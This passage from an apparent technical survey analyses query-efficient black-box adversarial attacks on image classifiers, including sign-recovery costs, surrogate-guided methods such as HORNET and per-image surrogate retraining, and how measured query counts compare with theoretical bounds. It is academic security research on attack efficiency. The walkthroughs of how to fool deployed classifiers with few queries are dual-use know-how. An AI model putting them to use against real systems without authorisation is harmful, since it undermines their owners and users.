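C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, ζ = 0.1, δ = 50% and C = 1, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses. (The paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is less than 200.) This estimate is very conservative. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, a direct calculation gives about 46 million guesses, still far too many for a real attack.

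Practical attacks do better by changing groups of pixels together. Another theorem compares two ways of choosing the groups, assuming that the gradient's signs form blocks. RayS and ADBA repeatedly halve the image, which takes on the order of log₂(d/b) queries to isolate a block of b values in an image with d values. DPAttack uses the groups already present in its starting pattern and needs on the order of one query for each group that overlaps the block. For a block of one value in a photograph with 150,528 values, halving takes about 17 queries and DPAttack takes as few as one.

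These figures are for recovering every sign, which an attacker rarely needs. Even the largest 2% of the gradient's entries number about 3,000, and in convolutional networks their blocks typically contain only one entry. Ignoring constants, recovering their signs would take about 51,000 queries by halving and 3,000 with the better groups. DPAttack's median of 39 queries shows that a rough match with the gradient is usually enough.

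### A better start and fewer directions

A surrogate can supply the first image to test. Suppose transferred images fool the target 60% of the time, and a query attack takes 180 queries on average. If the attacker tests the transferred image first and runs the query attack only when it fails, the average falls to 1 + 0.4 × 180, or 73 queries. The real saving is probably smaller, because images that resist transfer may also need more queries than average.

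In one experiment without a surrogate, a good starting image helped much more with a small query budget than with a large one. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, begin with an image of the chosen class and blend it into the original while preserving its edges. Their method needed an average of 251 queries to remove 60% of the ℓ2 distance between the two images, compared with 845 for the next fastest attack. They then used the result as the starting point for an existing attack, CGBA-H. After 1,000 queries in total, the median distance on a ResNet-50 was 41, compared with 59 for CGBA-H alone. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 4.0 and 4.2.

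A surrogate can also narrow the search by suggesting which directions to try. Suppose the attacker sees scores and measures the slope along q random orthogonal directions. The best direction they can build from these measurements typically has a cosine of about √(q/d) with the true gradient, where d is the number of input values. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 1,000 measurements give a cosine of about 0.08. A surrogate whose gradient has that cosine with the target's provides as much information about the direction as those 1,000 measurements, and one with a cosine of 0.2 replaces about 6,000. A surrogate can therefore save many queries even when it is too different from the target for reliable transfer.

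*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) combines both uses of the surrogate. The attack alternates between transfer steps on the surrogate and small changes tested on the target. It picks pixels for these changes more often where the surrogate's gradient is large. It also retrains the surrogate so that its gradient predicts the score changes observed on the target. On ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on nearly every image and needed fewer queries than earlier methods.

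Zheng and colleagues later found that attacks with a surrogate performed best, whether the attacker saw the target model's scores or only its labels. The attacks they compared also differed in search method, so the comparison does not show how many queries the surrogate alone saves.

### A few queries to set the size

An attacker can also use the target only to decide how large the perturbation should be, as in *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025). The attack crafts an example on the surrogate, tests it on the target, and doubles the perturbation size until an example succeeds. It then uses binary search to look for the smallest size that works.

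Suppose an image needs a perturbation of 20/255 and the attack starts at 1/255. It fails at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and succeeds at 32. It then succeeds at 24 and 20 but fails at 18 and 19, so the search takes ten queries.

Wu and colleagues tested more than 1,700 combinations of attack, surrogate, target and norm, with up to 20 steps to adjust the perturbation size. One test used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network as the surrogate and four defended networks as the targets. Six attacks that minimize the perturbation on the surrogate alone succeeded at most 5.6% of the time, consistent with the early finding that the smallest perturbations rarely transfer. HORNET with PGD succeeded 98.1% of the time on average. A simpler method that increased the perturbation size in fixed steps of 0.02, up to 0.3, succeeded 75.2% of the time on average.

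Most of HORNET's improvement came within five to seven queries. This fits the doubling procedure, which by then reaches perturbation sizes of 16/255 to 64/255 under the max norm.

These success rates are not comparable with those in the table above, because HORNET can enlarge the perturbation until the attack succeeds, so a success may be a visibly altered image. The comparison with attacks on the surrogate alone shows what a few queries add to a transfer attack, not how many queries an attacker saves by having a surrogate.

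Using several surrogates helped most against difficult targets. For one CIFAR-10 network protected by purification, HORNET's success rate with PGD under the max norm rose from 53.5% with one surrogate to 98.6% with an ensemble. The ensemble attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any of its surrogates, so part of the gain may come from making more attempts.

### Retraining the surrogate after each failure

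Chistyakova and Pautov train a surrogate for each image they attack. They start by having the target label 300 images, consisting of the original and similar ones. They then craft adversarial examples on the surrogate and test them on the target. If an example fails, they add it to the training set with the target's label, restrict the search to a smaller region around it, and retrain the surrogate.

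They prove that this must eventually succeed under certain conditions. Let δ be the perturbation limit, and let each search region be smaller than the previous step by a factor t. The surrogate's scores change by at most γ per unit of distance, and on every training example its top score leads the others by more than 2ε. The attack then needs at most about

ln(γδ/ε) / ln(1/t)

rounds. As the regions shrink, each new example lies closer to the one before. Eventually the two are so close that the surrogate must give them the same label. If the new example fools the surrogate, the surrogate must also label the previous one wrongly. But the surrogate learned that label from the target, so the previous example had already fooled the target.

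The theorem assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target has no adversarial example within the limit, this assumption must eventually fail, because the surrogate learns the correct label at every point tested. An attacker therefore cannot use the guarantee to show in advance that a particular target is vulnerable.

The formula is also of little use at the budgets tested. It gives about 250 rounds with the paper's values of t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125 and, for illustration, γ = 10 and ε = 0.1. A budget of 500 queries allows only about 20 rounds if 300 queries go to the first training set and each round tests ten examples.

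In the experiments, the surrogate made perturbations smaller but saved few queries. Against the ResNet-50, when the attacker saw only predicted labels, the attack used 488 queries on average and reached a mean perturbation of 0.153. The best attack without a surrogate, GeoDA, used 525 and reached 0.180. These query counts don't show how soon the attack first succeeded, because the attack keeps looking for smaller perturbations until its query budget runs out. The reported perturbation sizes may also be unreliable, since the mean of 0.153 is larger than the stated limit of 0.125.

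### Comparing the counts with the proved bounds

A measured query count is only an upper bound on how many queries an attacker needs, because a better attack may succeed with fewer. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, for example, ADBA took 100 queries to fool the classifier on about half of the images, and DPAttack took 50.

Głuch and Urbanke's entropy bound sets a minimum instead, but it was only about five queries in the earlier example of a classifier with 1% risk. Attacks that use 50 queries and attacks that use 5,000 are both consistent with that minimum, so the bound cannot explain why real attacks need as many queries as they do.

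The attackers also know different things. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker can train any number of surrogates before its first query. DPAttack and GuidedRay have no surrogate and must learn about the target almost entirely from its answers. HORNET is closer to the theoretical attacker in this respect. Its five to seven queries and the theoretical bound of five measure different quantities, so their closeness means little.

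Experiments measure the number of queries needed to fool one image, while the theorem concerns the number needed to choose one perturbation function for all inputs. An attacker who uses 180 queries on each of 10,000 photographs makes 1.8 million queries in total and needs more for each new photograph. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker might make 20,000 queries once and then alter any number of inputs without querying the target again.

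Neither count can simply be converted into the other, because the attacker in the experiments can react to the target's answers about the image under attack, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's attacker must commit to the whole function first. An attack that succeeds on most images with 40 queries each doesn't show that 40 queries are enough to choose a good function. Conversely, a proof that choosing the function takes thousands of queries doesn't rule out attacking an individual image with far fewer.

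A surrogate trained once on the target's outputs, as in the early attack by Papernot and colleagues, can be used to alter any number of inputs. Chistyakova and Pautov train their surrogate around a single image, so they have to build a new one for each image.

The bounds for convex classifiers count queries per input, but they guarantee a nearly minimal change against every classifier in the family. With 150,528 features and ten steps of binary search, the multi-line search could take about three million queries. DPAttack can stop after a few dozen because it accepts any perturbation within the limit and has no worst-case guarantee.
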